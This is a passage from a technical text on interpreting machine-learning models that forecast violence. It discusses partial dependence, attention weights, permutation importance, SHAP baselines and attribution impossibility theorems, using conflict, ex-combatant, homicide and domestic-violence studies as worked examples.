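A model that never gives a probability of 0.50 can still rank the dangerous pairs first, so the zero for logistic regression is weaker evidence against it than it seems. With a lower threshold, it would predict some disputes too. Beck and colleagues anticipated this objection and said that no threshold would bring it close to the network. A direct test would be to count the disputes among the 28 pair-years that logistic regression ranked highest, but the article doesn't report that number.

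### Risk curves for two kinds of pair

Beck and colleagues drew each curve by varying one input and holding the others constant. They did this for two artificial pairs of states. The high-risk pair had the median value of each input among pair-years with a dispute, and the low-risk pair had the medians among peaceful pair-years. For democracy, they varied both states' scores and drew a contour map.

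The network and logistic regression differed most for the high-risk pair. One year after the pair's last dispute, the network estimated a risk of almost 0.80, compared with less than 0.25 from logistic regression. The network's estimate fell to nearly zero after about a decade of peace. Its risk curves for military inequality and alliance similarity changed direction, and a large change in either variable could move the risk by more than 50 percentage points. Logistic regression can't produce such curves unless the analyst adds terms for them.

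Democracy had no visible effect on the low-risk pair but changed the high-risk pair's risk score by up to about 40 points. That pair's risk was lowest when both states were very democratic and highest when both had middling democracy scores. Few real pairs had two middling scores, and Beck and colleagues noted that the margins of error, which they left off the map, would be much wider there.

The flat result for the low-risk pair is weak evidence for the conjecture, because the graphs show probabilities, and even a large change in the logit barely moves a very low probability. The curves that change direction are better evidence that the network learned something logistic regression could not. Converting logits to probabilities preserves their order, so it cannot turn a rising line into one that rises and falls.

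Beck and colleagues also took the accuracy of the forecasts as confirmation of a lasting causal structure. But a forecast can be accurate when an input is only a proxy for a cause. A dispute last year might raise the score because the two states still have an unsettled border, even if that dispute caused nothing. The curve for democracy holds the number of years since the last dispute constant, so it leaves out any effect democracy had by preventing earlier disputes and lengthening the peace.

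### Average curves and individual curves

Each curve in the 2000 article describes one artificial pair. A partial dependence plot instead averages over real cases. To calculate it, a computer sets one input to the same value in every case, leaves each case's other inputs as they are, and averages the predictions. It then repeats this for other values of the input:

partial dependence on input i at value u = (1/n) × Σ_k f(u, other inputs of case k)

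Here f is the network's output and n is the number of cases. The same calculation without the averaging gives an individual curve for each case.

The small network from the first section shows how the two can differ. It gives a high score only to men who have a previous violent arrest (x1) and are under 25 (x2). Suppose half the men in a sample are under 25.

| | Logit without arrest | Logit with arrest | Effect of arrest |
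| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A man under 25 | −3 | 1 | +4 |
| A man of 25 or over | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Average (partial dependence) | −3 | −1 | +2 |

An arrest does not raise the score by 2 logits for any man in the sample. In probabilities, the average rises from 0.05 to 0.39, but each man's score either stays at 0.05 or rises to 0.73. If only one man in 20 were under 25, the average effect would fall to 0.2 logits, and an arrest would seem to matter little, even though the network would not have changed. Beck and colleagues suspected the same problem in research on war. An average curve can even be flat for an important input, if the input raises the score in half the cases and lowers it by the same amount in the rest.

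In their own data, a generalised additive model also gave curves that changed direction for military inequality and similar alliances. But the model averages over all cases, and the effects it estimated were much smaller than those the network showed for high-risk pairs.

Individual curves reveal this variation, but 23,529 lines on one graph would be unreadable unless the analyst grouped or coloured them by another input. Like average curves, they can also require predictions for unrealistic cases. Plotting the effect of being neighbours, for example, means scoring the United States and Poland as if they shared a border. The training data contain no such case, so that part of the curve depends on how the network extrapolates.

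Like the randomising method, these plots use only the network's outputs, so they can show what a score depends on but not how the network computes it.

### The exchange of 2004

In *Untangling Neural Nets* (2004), the political scientists de Marchi, Gelpi and Grynaviski challenged the comparison with logistic regression. They objected to the regression Beck and colleagues had used, to how that team had judged forecasts, and to what the flexible approach would mean for building theories. They repeated the analysis with a more complete logistic regression and added linear discriminant analysis, the method Gordon had used as a comparison. The network did not do substantially better than either, so they preferred the traditional models because these are better suited to testing hypotheses.

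Beck, King and Zeng (2004) replied in the same issue with *Theory and Evidence in International Conflict*. They welcomed the agreement that the new results were consistent with their conjecture and that researchers should judge models on cases not used for fitting, but they rejected the rest. When they judged both models by the same criterion, they found that the network forecast better. By their measure, it improved on the logistic regression by as much as the logistic regression improved on a model with no theoretical variables.

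That comparison doesn't show whether the gain was substantial, because a gain equal to that from the theoretical variables would be small if those variables had added little to the forecasts. The two sides could have agreed on the numbers and still disagreed about whether the gain justified using a model that is harder to interpret.

In the second part of their reply, Beck and colleagues argued that their critics had built an assumption about how democracy affects war into their regression when they should have estimated the effect. Similarly, in the small network example, an analyst who uses a logistic regression without an interaction term assumes, before seeing any data, that an arrest has the same effect on the logit at every age. If that assumption is wrong, a significance test on the arrest coefficient won't reveal it.

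But the same example also supports de Marchi and colleagues. The logistic regression 4·x1·x2 − 3 reproduces all eight of the network's scores with one term and a constant, so a well-chosen regression can match a network and be much easier to read. It is hard to know which term to include, but plots of a trained network can suggest one, which the analyst can then test in a regression on new cases.

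Beck and colleagues also pointed out that logistic regression is a limiting special case of a neural network, so a network can fit the training data at least as well. The extra flexibility can help or hurt on new data, as shown by the drop in the network's results after 1985.

### What current forecasts depend on

Researchers now forecast whether a conflict will occur and how many people will die in it, often by month, for whole countries or small squares on a map. In *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction*, an overview of the field, Mittermaier and Gottwick (2026) report that past conflict is by far the strongest predictor, especially over short periods. Past conflict is of little help in predicting where a new one will begin.

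Mittermaier and Gottwick used a random forest, which is not a neural network, to forecast communal violence in West Africa. Once the model had data on past and nearby violence, adding data on the environment or on government made no real difference to its accuracy. Accuracy often varied more between repeated runs of the same model than between models given different data. Mittermaier and Gottwick argue that past violence already reflects the effects of drought and bad government, so those factors can contribute to violence without improving a forecast.

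Their results also show how much a ranking of causes depends on the method. When they left out past conflict, the environmental data gave better forecasts than the data on government. When they included all the data and used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs, government contributed more to the predictions than the environment.

### Whether attention explains a forecast

Several recent conflict forecasters are transformers, the type of network used in large language models. In *Taking time seriously*, Walterskirchen, Oswald and colleagues (2026) forecast conflict deaths with a temporal fusion transformer. This model can combine fixed facts about a country with changing monthly data, and it forecasts a range of probabilities for several periods ahead. They report that it beat the benchmarks of an award-winning early warning system on several measures, and present interpretability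 as one of its main strengths. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) describes such a model among the entries in a forecasting contest. It attributes the model's interpretability to attention, which yields importance scores for the variables and can pick out seasonal patterns and extreme events.

Attention is a weighted average. For each forecast, the network calculates a share for every month in a country's recent history, and the shares add up to 1. It multiplies its information about each month by that month's share and adds up the products. Unlike ordinary weights, these shares, called attention weights, are recalculated for every case. Temporal fusion transformers also calculate variable-selection weights, which are similar but divide the total among inputs such as past deaths or rainfall.

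The month with the largest attention weight may not be the main reason for the forecast. Suppose the weights for January, February and March are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the network summarizes those months as the numbers 0, 5 and 20. The weighted sum is 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 3. March contributes 2 of the 3 despite having the smallest weight, and January contributes nothing. Weights of 0.4, 0.6 and 0 would also give 3, so the sum alone doesn't show which months received attention.

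A defender of attention as an explanation can answer that the network did use 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and would not have calculated the other weights from this country's record. January also matters more than one would guess from the products. If an analyst deletes January and the network divides its weight proportionally between the other two months, their weights become 0.67 and 0.33, and the result rises from 3 to 10. January was keeping the forecast down by taking up most of the total weight. But nobody could learn this from the attention weights without also knowing the numbers they multiply.

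Those numbers are harder to interpret in a real model. A temporal fusion transformer has recurrent layers, which carry information forward from one month to the next. The information stored for March may come partly from January, so a large attention weight on March doesn't necessarily mean that events in March mattered most. Variable-selection weights have a similar problem, because later layers can amplify an input with a small weight or discard one with a large weight.

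Attention weights accurately record one step in the computation, but they don't establish what the forecast depends on. Changing January's data and running the model again would directly test whether the forecast depends on that month.

Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, say that one rival transformer is hard to interpret because it offers only attention maps. Their own transformer also uses attention, but they explain the model in three other ways. A gate multiplies each input by a non-negative number, and training pushes these numbers towards zero. Ablation removes an input and measures how much worse the forecasts become. Elasticity measures how strongly the forecast responds to a small change in an input.

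The size of a gate has some of the same ambiguity as Garson's shares, because larger weights in the next layer can make up for a smaller gate. A gate of exactly zero is much more informative, because it removes the input from the model.

Iacus and colleagues found that recent violence and its spread from neighbouring areas dominated their forecasts. Slow-changing features of a country added little to forecasts over short periods, which fits the results from West Africa. The researchers describe climate stress as a "primary driver" of conflict in some regions, but their methods measure what the forecasts depend on, which may not be what causes the violence.

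*Integrating XAI for Predictive Conflict Analytics* (2024), a conference poster, reports another attempt to find which past periods influence a transformer's predictions. It used integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up the output's sensitivity to each input as the inputs move from a baseline to their actual values. Across all countries, no clear pattern over time emerged. Averaging over countries could hide patterns that differ between conflicts, as a partial dependence curve can.

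### A word list from a network

Another approach is to extract something readable from a network and use it in the network's place. Häffner, Hofer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Introducing an Interpretable Deep Learning Approach to Domain-Specific Dictionary Creation*, using about 14,000 reports on conflicts around the world written by experts at the International Crisis Group between 2003 and 2021. They trained networks to estimate the logarithm of the number of deaths in a country in a given month from the words in that month's report. The inputs came from the 3,000 most frequent words and 1,000 two-word phrases, ignoring their order in the text.

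They then measured how sensitive the estimate was to each word. For every report in the training data, they calculated how fast the estimate would change if the word's input increased slightly. They squared these rates, averaged them and took the square root to get the word's score. If the average of the unsquared rates was negative, they gave the score a minus sign.

Squaring prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling, but it makes a word with mixed effects look consistent. If a word has a rate of +2 in half the reports and −1 in the other half, its score is 1.58, and the dictionary adds 1.58 wherever the word appears, even in the reports where the network would have lowered its estimate.

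The finished dictionary has 1,100 entries. To score a report, a reader adds up the values of the words it contains and divides by the report's length. The report on Afghanistan for September 2003 is 90 words long after common words are removed. Its positive values add up to 25.46, including 1.56 each time a form of "kill" appears, and its negative values subtract 3.72, so its score is (25.46 − 3.72) / 90, or 0.24. A random forest then converts the score into an estimate of deaths. Because this second model has only one input, a single curve can show its estimate for every score.

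The dictionary was almost as accurate as the networks. On reports from 2021, it accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of deaths, compared with 65 per cent for the best of the ten networks and 64 per cent for the average network. ConfliBERT, a language model specialised in political conflict, reached 60 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the dictionary, however, because Häffner and colleagues chose the network settings that produced the best dictionary. The dictionary and the network could also be equally accurate overall but disagree about individual reports, so the word scores may not explain a particular estimate by the network.

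The network may have used some words on the list to recognise places. Häffner and colleagues had tried to remove the names of people and places, so that the dictionary would not simply reflect which countries were violent. But the ten words most strongly associated with more deaths include "plateau" as well as "cartel", "insurgent" and "wounded", and Plateau is a Nigerian state with a history of communal violence. The word most strongly associated with fewer deaths is "Preval", followed by "prince". René Préval was president of Haiti, whose capital is Port-au-Prince. The network's 64 per cent accuracy figure alone would have given no reason to suspect that it might be recognising places.

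The list is less useful for understanding how a conflict starts. Each report describes the same month as the deaths it is matched with, so the dictionary measures violence that has already happened. "Wounded" has a high score because experts use the word when people have been attacked, whatever led to the attack.

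## Ranking the factors behind violence among former combatants and in homicide data

Surveys of people who have already been violent raise a similar problem, because the answers may describe the results of the violence as well as what led to it. In *Uncovering social-contextual and individual mental health factors associated with violence*, Santamaría-García, Baez and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on such a survey and ranked 162 possible factors. The respondents were 26,349 former members of Colombian guerrilla and paramilitary groups, more than 90 per cent of those who demobilised between 2003 and 2012.

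### The Colombian survey

The government agency responsible for reintegration questioned the former combatants between 2010 and 2013. Some questions covered social factors, such as abuse, exclusion, poverty, loyalty to the armed group and beliefs that made violence seem normal. Many of these asked separately about life before, during and after membership in the group. Others covered psychiatric symptoms, personality traits and coping skills. Respondents also reported whether they had committed violence for each of four motives.

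For each motive, the researchers compared 4,035 people who confessed to violence of that kind alone with 4,035 who denied it. They also compared 2,117 people who confessed to all four kinds with 2,117 who denied them all. They matched the two groups in each comparison by age, sex and education. Half the people in each dataset were therefore violent, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

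| Kind of violence | Motive | Network accuracy (%) | Random forest accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consequentialist | The group's strategic goals | 92.3 | 75 |
| Appetitive | Pleasure | 91.5 | 79 |
| Retaliatory | Revenge | 92.9 | 77 |
| Impulsive | Anger or impulse | 87.5 | 66 |
| Global | All four | 96.2 | 89 |

The accuracy figures for the networks are probably too high. The researchers set aside a fifth of each dataset for testing, but they trained each network until its accuracy on that fifth peaked and reported that peak as the result. Gordon's prison study had the same flaw.

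The even split also makes the models look more useful than they would be in practice, because only about 8 per cent of the whole sample confessed to all four kinds of violence. The random forest correctly identified 91 per cent of these people and 88 per cent of those who denied everything. Among 80 people who confessed to all four kinds and 920 who denied everything, it would flag about 73 people correctly and 110 wrongly.

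### A ranking taken from a different model

Each network had four hidden layers of 162 units and therefore more than 100,000 weights. Santamaría-García and colleagues described the deep-learning results as uninterpretable and used the random forest to find the most important factors, so the ranking describes the forest rather than the neural networks.

Each tree in a random forest sorts people into smaller and smaller groups, using one factor at a time. The forest ranks factors by how well they separate violent from nonviolent people, which the researchers measured with Gini impurity. If a share p of a group is violent, the group's impurity is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for an even mix and 0 for a group that is all violent or all nonviolent. Suppose a tree uses a factor to split 100 people, half of them violent, into two groups of 50, one 80 per cent violent and the other 20 per cent. Both groups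 have an impurity of 0.32, so the split reduces impurity by 0.18. A factor's importance is its average reduction across all the splits that use it.

The researchers then removed the lowest-ranked factor, retrained the forest, and repeated this until one factor was left. For global violence, 20 factors gave almost the same accuracy as all 162. The top factor was the average score for adversity, such as abuse and exclusion, before joining the armed group. An item about loyalty to the group came second. Fifteen of the 20 factors were social, and the other five were individual factors, covering antisocial, paranoid and borderline traits and symptoms of mania and post-traumatic stress. For impulsive violence, individual factors made up at least 15 of the top 20, though the first four were social.

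The social factors may have ranked higher partly because of how the researchers coded the answers. They entered answers as yes or no, but for the social factors they also added averages of many answers. A tree can divide people in only one way on a yes/no item but in many ways on an average, so an average has more opportunities to fit the data, including random patterns. Seven of the top 11 factors for global violence were averages of social items. The study describes no such averages for the individual factors, so it did not compare the two groups of factors on equal terms.

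Finally, the researchers trained new networks on only the top 20 factors for each kind of violence. In their results table, accuracy changed by less than 2.5 percentage points, but their text gives 74 per cent for consequentialist violence where the table gives 90. Similar accuracy would show that 20 factors are enough for a network, but not that the original network relied on those 20 when it had all 162. The original networks were much more accurate than the forest, by 22 points for impulsive violence. If that gap is real, the networks learned something the forest did not, and the forest's ranking leaves it out.

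### Permutation importance and correlated inputs

Permutation importance is a version of the randomising method from the tests on simulated data, and it works with any model. The analyst shuffles one input's values among the people in the test data, so that each person receives someone else's value, and leaves all the other inputs alone. The importance of the input is the resulting loss of accuracy:

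importance of input i = accuracy on the original data − accuracy after shuffling input i

The analyst usually repeats the shuffling several times and averages the results.

Correlated inputs make the results hard to interpret. Suppose each person gives the same answer to three survey questions, Q1, Q2 and Q3. Half the people answer yes, and the answer matches whether they were violent 90 per cent of the time. A model that uses only Q1 is 90 per cent accurate. After the analyst shuffles Q1, half the people have the same answer as before and half have the opposite one. The model is correct for 90 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second. Accuracy falls to 50 per cent, so Q1 has an importance of 40 percentage points.

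Other models give everyone the same score but produce different rankings.

| Model | Importance of Q1 | Importance of Q2 | Importance of Q3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses Q1 only | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses Q2 only | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Averages Q1 and Q2, with a coin toss for ties | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Takes the majority of all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The random starting weights could determine which of the first two models training produces, so retraining can make Q1 and Q2 swap places in the ranking. In the averaging model, they share the importance. In the majority model, shuffling one question changes nothing because the other two still form a majority, so every question has an importance of 0 even though the model uses only these questions. Shuffling all three together, so that each person gets another person's full set of answers, would lower every model's score by 40 points. This reliably measures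 the importance of the group but doesn't divide it among the questions.

Shuffling an input measures how much a particular trained model relies on it. To measure whether the input contains information that the others lack, an analyst can instead remove it and retrain the model. Here, every question scores 0 on this measure in every model, because the retrained model can use one of the other questions.

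The factors in the Colombian data appear to overlap a lot. In another test, Santamaría-García and colleagues removed the factors for global violence starting with the most important, and the forest's accuracy fell only after they had removed 100. Three of the top 20 factors, ranked 3rd, 7th and 11th, were averages that correlated strongly with other inputs. Removing all three left accuracy at 89 per cent, so even a factor ranked third can be unnecessary for prediction.

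Such overlap is common among risk factors for violence. *Network analysis of risk factors for firearm assault* mapped the correlations among risk factors in 1,506 people aged 18 to 24 from four American trauma centres. (The "network" in the title is this map, not a neural network.) Depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress formed one group, and alcohol, drugs and bad behaviour by friends formed another. In data like these, whether a model ranks depression above or below anxiety may depend on small random differences in training.

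A stable ranking of factors from random forests is weak evidence that separately trained neural networks would agree. The Colombian researchers trained 30 forests and took it as a good sign that the top 20 factors kept similar positions. But any two of those forests shared about 97 per cent of their training cases, so similar rankings are not surprising. Random forests also tend to spread importance among correlated inputs, because each tree considers only a random selection of inputs at each step.

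### From a high rank to a cause

Santamaría-García and colleagues call the factors "determinants" of violence in their summary, but they also write that their data "cannot be considered causal in any sense". One reason is the order of events. Adversity after leaving the armed group ranked 18th for global violence, but it cannot have caused what people did while they were members. Post-traumatic stress may result from committing violence, as the sedatives in Gordon's prison data may have. The researchers also raise the possibility that people who had been violent exaggerate their past loyalty to the group to explain what they did.

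A factor can also rank high because something else affects how people answer questions about both that factor and violence. Someone willing to confess to violence may be more willing to admit to paranoia, debts or illegal income. Such differences in candour would make the models more accurate, because candid people would report more violence and more of everything else. The researchers argue that reporting biases would make their models less accurate, which is true if people conceal things at random.

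A low rank doesn't rule out a cause either. Every respondent had belonged to an armed group, so membership couldn't help a model distinguish violent respondents from nonviolent ones, even though many of the violent ones might never have hurt anyone if they hadn't joined. The matching also prevented age, sex and education from helping a model predict violence, whatever their effects on it.

To show that loyalty to an armed group causes violence, researchers would need to change people's loyalty and see whether violence changed too. They could offer a programme meant to weaken ties to former commanders, assign places by lottery, and record violence over the following years among people who got a place and people who didn't. The lottery would make the two groups similar, on average, in candour, childhood and everything else. Researchers would also need to check that the programme had changed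 loyalty and had not reduced violence in some other way, such as by helping people find work.

Nobody could run such an experiment on childhood abuse. Following children over time would show that the abuse came before the violence, but poverty or a violent neighbourhood might still have caused both. A child-protection policy that began earlier in some districts than in others for unrelated reasons would provide better evidence.

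### Six explanation tools and six experts in Belém

Different methods can also rank the same model's inputs differently. Ribeiro Filho, Carneiro and colleagues (2022), in *Black Box Model Explanations and the Expectation of Human Interpretation*, tested this on a model that predicts homicides in the Brazilian city of Belém. The model uses the month and the numbers of 34 types of crime in police reports to estimate whether a homicide will occur in a neighbourhood the next month. The researchers compared 11 types of model on 2,004 cases and chose a random forest, which was 76 per cent accurate, compared with 74 per cent for a neural network.

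They then ranked the forest's 35 inputs with six software tools.

| Tool | How it scores an input |
| --- | --- |
| Eli5 | Replaces the input with random values from the same distribution and measures the loss of accuracy |
| Dalex | Reverses the order of the input's values among the cases and measures the loss of accuracy |
| Lofo | Removes the input, retrains the model and measures the loss of accuracy |
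| SHAP | Divides each prediction among the inputs, using Shapley values |
| CIU | Measures how far the prediction can move when the input varies |
| Skater | Disturbs the input and measures how much the predictions change |

Eli5, Dalex and Lofo require data on where homicides occurred, while the other three use only the model's predictions. If the model has learned a chance pattern, an input can affect its predictions without making them more accurate. Such an input can rank high with SHAP but have no importance when Eli5 is computed on new cases.

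No two of the six rankings had a correlation above 0.4, and the correlation between Eli5 and Lofo was −0.4. Lofo retrains the model and Eli5 does not, so they treat overlapping inputs differently. Many crimes probably rise and fall together across neighbourhoods, which would make the difference larger.

The tools agreed more about the top-ranked inputs than the correlations indicate. Five of the six ranked threats first. SHAP and Eli5 had the same top three, which were threats, bodily injury and assault in that order, and shared eight of their top ten inputs. Most of their disagreement must therefore be about the other 25 inputs, many of which may hardly affect the predictions.

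In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues call such conflicts between explanations the disagreement problem and measure them in several ways. Feature agreement is the share of top inputs that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared inputs that hold the same position in both rankings, and sign agreement counts only those with the same direction of effect. For the top ten inputs in Belém, SHAP and Eli5 have a feature agreement of 80 per cent but a rank agreement of 40 per cent. Sign agreement cannot be calculated because the rankings don't include directions of effect.

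Krishna and colleagues found severe disagreement in some cases but not others. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simpler model that imitates the original near that case. On a network that classifies photographs, its feature agreement with SHAP was 95 per cent. Krishna and colleagues also showed people conflicting explanations from six methods in a setting based on COMPAS, an American score for the risk of reoffending.

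Ribeiro Filho and colleagues also compared the tools with human judgement. Before seeing the tools' results, six public-security experts each chose the ten inputs they thought most closely related to homicide and ranked them. The correlation between two experts' rankings averaged 0.04. Two pairs agreed almost perfectly, while another pair had a correlation of −0.70. Each correlation covers only the inputs that both experts had chosen, and the pair at −0.70 shared just five.

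Together the experts had chosen 16 inputs, and 12 of these appeared in at least one tool's top ten. The researchers concluded that the tools had met 75 per cent of human expectations. But the six top-ten lists together contained 21 of the 35 inputs, so about 60 per cent of the experts' choices would have appeared in at least one list even if they had chosen at random.

Closer agreement between the experts and the tools would not have shown that the explanations were faithful, because the experts judged which crimes go with homicide in the city, while the tools measured what the forest's predictions depended on. Experts chose four inputs that none of the tools did, including rape and marital conflict. The experts could be right that these matter even if the tools correctly measured that the forest makes little use of them. The researchers concluded that CIU was the most suitable tool because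 its ranking came closest to those of two experts, but this conclusion is about how plausible the ranking is to those experts.

### Shapley values in the example network

SHAP, one of the most widely used explanation tools, uses a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley developed in the 1950s for dividing a game's winnings among players who won them together. SHAP treats the inputs as the players, and the difference between a person's score and the score of a reference case, called the baseline, as the winnings.

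The calculation starts with the baseline and replaces its values with the person's own, one input at a time. Each input gets credit for the change in the score at the moment of its replacement. The credit may depend on the order, so the calculation goes through every possible order and averages the results. In symbols:

Shapley value of input i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

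Here n is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that doesn't include i, and v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the person's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

The example network has three inputs: a previous violent arrest (x1), being under 25 (x2) and being on probation (x3). Its logit is 1 if x1 and x2 are both present and −3 otherwise. In this example, all three inputs are present for a man and absent in the baseline. The difference to divide among the inputs is 4 logits, and three inputs have six possible orders.

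| Order of replacement | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 | Credit to x3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1, x2, x3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Probation correctly gets a Shapley value of 0. Deleting the arrest lowers the man's logit by 4, and so does changing his age to 40. The Shapley values divide those 4 logits equally between the arrest and his age, so the arrest gets 2, half the drop that deleting it causes.

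Exact Shapley values become impractical to calculate as the number of inputs grows. The 35 inputs in Belém have about 34 billion possible subsets, so software has to estimate the values or use a shortcut suited to the type of model. To rank inputs for a whole model, SHAP users usually average the absolute Shapley values over many cases, so the ranking, like Garson's shares, doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the prediction.

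### Choosing a baseline

The man's Shapley values depend on the baseline. If the baseline is a man of 25 or over who has a previous violent arrest and is not on probation, age gets all 4 logits. The man being scored also has a previous violent arrest, so replacing that feature (x1) with its baseline value changes nothing.

An analyst can also use many reference cases and average the results. With all eight combinations of the three inputs as reference cases, the arrest and age get 1.5 logits each. These add up to 3 logits, the difference between the man's logit of 1 and the average of −2 across the eight combinations.

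| Baseline | x1 | x2 | x3 | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three absent | 2 | 2 | 0 | Why is his score higher than that of an older man with no such arrest and no probation? |
| Only x1 present | 0 | 4 | 0 | Why is his score higher than that of an older man with a previous violent arrest? |
| All eight combinations equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | Why is his score higher than the average over all combinations? |
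| Half arrested, one in 20 under 25 | 1.05 | 2.85 | 0 | Why is his score higher than the average in a mostly older population? |

The last row assumes that arrests are equally common among younger and older men. In that row, age gets more than twice as much credit as the arrest, although the man and the network are the same. An agency that started using the network on an older population and updated the reference cases would therefore give the same man a different explanation for the same score.

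Each of the four rows is a correct answer to a different question, but someone who doesn't know the baseline could misread the second row as evidence that the arrest has no effect on the score, even though deleting the arrest would lower the logit by 4.

When inputs are correlated, an analyst must also choose how to fill in the missing ones. The calculations above use baseline values, even if combining them with the man's own values produces a combination that never occurs. Conditional SHAP uses only values that occur together with the ones already known. Suppose the men on probation are exactly those with a previous violent arrest, and half the men are under 25, whatever their arrest record. Conditional SHAP then gives the arrest 0.67 logits, probation 0.67 and age 1.67. The network's output never depends on probation, but probation gets credit because it reveals that a man has been arrested.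 Conditional SHAP therefore measures how much each fact helps someone predict the score, while the ordinary version measures how much the network's output responds to each fact.

### The impossibility theorem

A clinician or prisoner may want to know how a score would change if one input changed slightly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that attribution methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients, cannot reliably determine this.

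- Complete: the attributions add up to the difference between the person's score and the average score of the baseline.
- Linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's attribution is the same as if its function were the whole model.

Suppose a network's only input is the number of previous arrests, and the baseline is zero arrests. For a man with five arrests, any complete attribution method must give that input an attribution equal to his logit minus the logit for zero arrests. Three very different networks can have the same attribution.

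| Network | Change in logit over the first three arrests | Change for each later arrest | Attribution for five arrests | Effect of a sixth arrest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady rise | +3 | +1 | 5 | +1 |
| Rise, then fall | +7 | −1 | 5 | −1 |
| Rise, then no change | +5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

An analyst can't tell from the attribution of 5 whether another arrest would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged. The example also holds for networks with more inputs because, by linearity, adding separate functions for the other inputs doesn't change the attribution for arrests.

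The theorem has two conditions. First, the input must be able to vary around the person's value, and the baseline must include values outside the range of changes the user is asking about. Second, the possible models must be flexible enough that, near the person's value, they can behave in either of the ways the user wants to distinguish, and elsewhere they can follow straight-line segments. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet the second condition.

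Suppose a user wants to tell from an attribution whether the score is rising or falling near the person's value. The test's specificity is the chance of correctly recognising a rising model, and its sensitivity is the chance of correctly recognising a falling one, each taken for the model on which the test does worst. Under the two conditions, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

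A coin toss has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5 each, so it reaches this limit. The same result applies to detecting whether an input has any local effect.

The proof assumes continuous inputs, though Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to inputs with more than a few distinct values. It could therefore apply to ages and crime counts, but it doesn't directly cover yes/no answers, which make up most of the Colombian survey. A related problem can still occur with yes/no inputs. In the example network, the arrest had a Shapley value of 0 when measured from one baseline, even though deleting it would change the score.

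Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average cases, because a theorem about the worst case might matter little in practice if training rarely produced such models. For a family of simple curves with random coefficients, the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight real datasets. For 20 test cases at a time, they moved an input by up to 10 per cent of its range and checked whether the attribution had indicated the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing. Simpler methods, such as the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes at the person's exact values, could do better on data in tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

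Attributions can correctly describe a linear model, and a gradient is reliable for a small enough change. A user with a specific question can also change the input and run the model again. Two runs are enough to find out whether the man with five arrests would score lower if he had four. This requires a lot of computation only when the question involves many inputs at once.

### Defending attributions

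A defender of SHAP could reply that its attribution is correct, since the man's arrests do account for a difference of 5 logits from a man with none in all three networks. The theorem concerns what people infer from that number. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example in which clinical trial researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. On this view, the inference is at fault, and attributions remain useful for comparing a case with a clearly stated baseline. The reply is sound, but one of the main reasons people want explanations is to find out what would change a score, and such a comparison does not reliably show that.

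In the preprint *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) also defend SHAP as a correct calculation for any single model. They argue that the problem is relying on one model when inputs are correlated. In 68 per cent of the 77 public datasets they examined, retraining could make inputs swap places in the ranking. They wrongly describe the earlier theorem as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, when SHAP has both, but their own argument doesn't depend on that mistake.

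They prove that when inputs are correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts every input above or below every other, unlike in the earlier theorem. The two single-question models in the survey example show why. A faithful ranking puts Q1 above Q2 for one model and Q2 above Q1 for the other. A stable ranking gives the same order for both, so it must be wrong about one of them unless it declares a tie, which makes it incomplete.

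Caraker and colleagues recommend treating inputs as tied when the differences between them are too small to be reliable. Their method, DASH, does this after training many models and averaging their SHAP values. They report that with at least 25 models, fewer than 1 per cent of comparisons change order. They also checked their proofs by computer, which confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe real models well. Several of their more precise results apply only to methods based on decision trees.

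For research like the Colombian study, a tie between loyalty to the group and childhood adversity would be more informative than an order that changes with each retraining. For one person's score, the average attribution has the same drawback as averaged weight formulas, because it describes 25 models and only one produced the score. Averaging also doesn't overcome the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues. If 25 networks each give a man's five arrests an attribution of 5, the average is also 5, whether a sixth arrest would raise or lower their scores.

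## Highlighting words in police reports of domestic violence

Software can explain a network's score for a text by highlighting the words that seem to have raised or lowered it. Karystianis, Cabral and colleagues (2021), in *Utilizing Text Mining, Data Linkage and Deep Learning*, tried this on networks that predict domestic-violence offences from Australian police and health records. One of the networks was BERT, a transformer that had learned general English from Wikipedia and a large collection of books.

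### Half a million police events

Police in New South Wales recorded 492,393 domestic-violence events between 2005 and 2016. For each event, officers filled in fixed fields, such as the relationship between the people involved, and wrote an account of what happened. The researchers had already built software that searched these accounts for 44 types of abuse, 17 types of injury and 126 mental illnesses. The software could not reliably match these details to people when an event involved several accused people or victims, so the researchers kept only the 416,441 events with one of each. They then added psychiatric diagnoses from hospitals and emergency departments.

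They sorted the events into three classes, and most events belonged to more than one.

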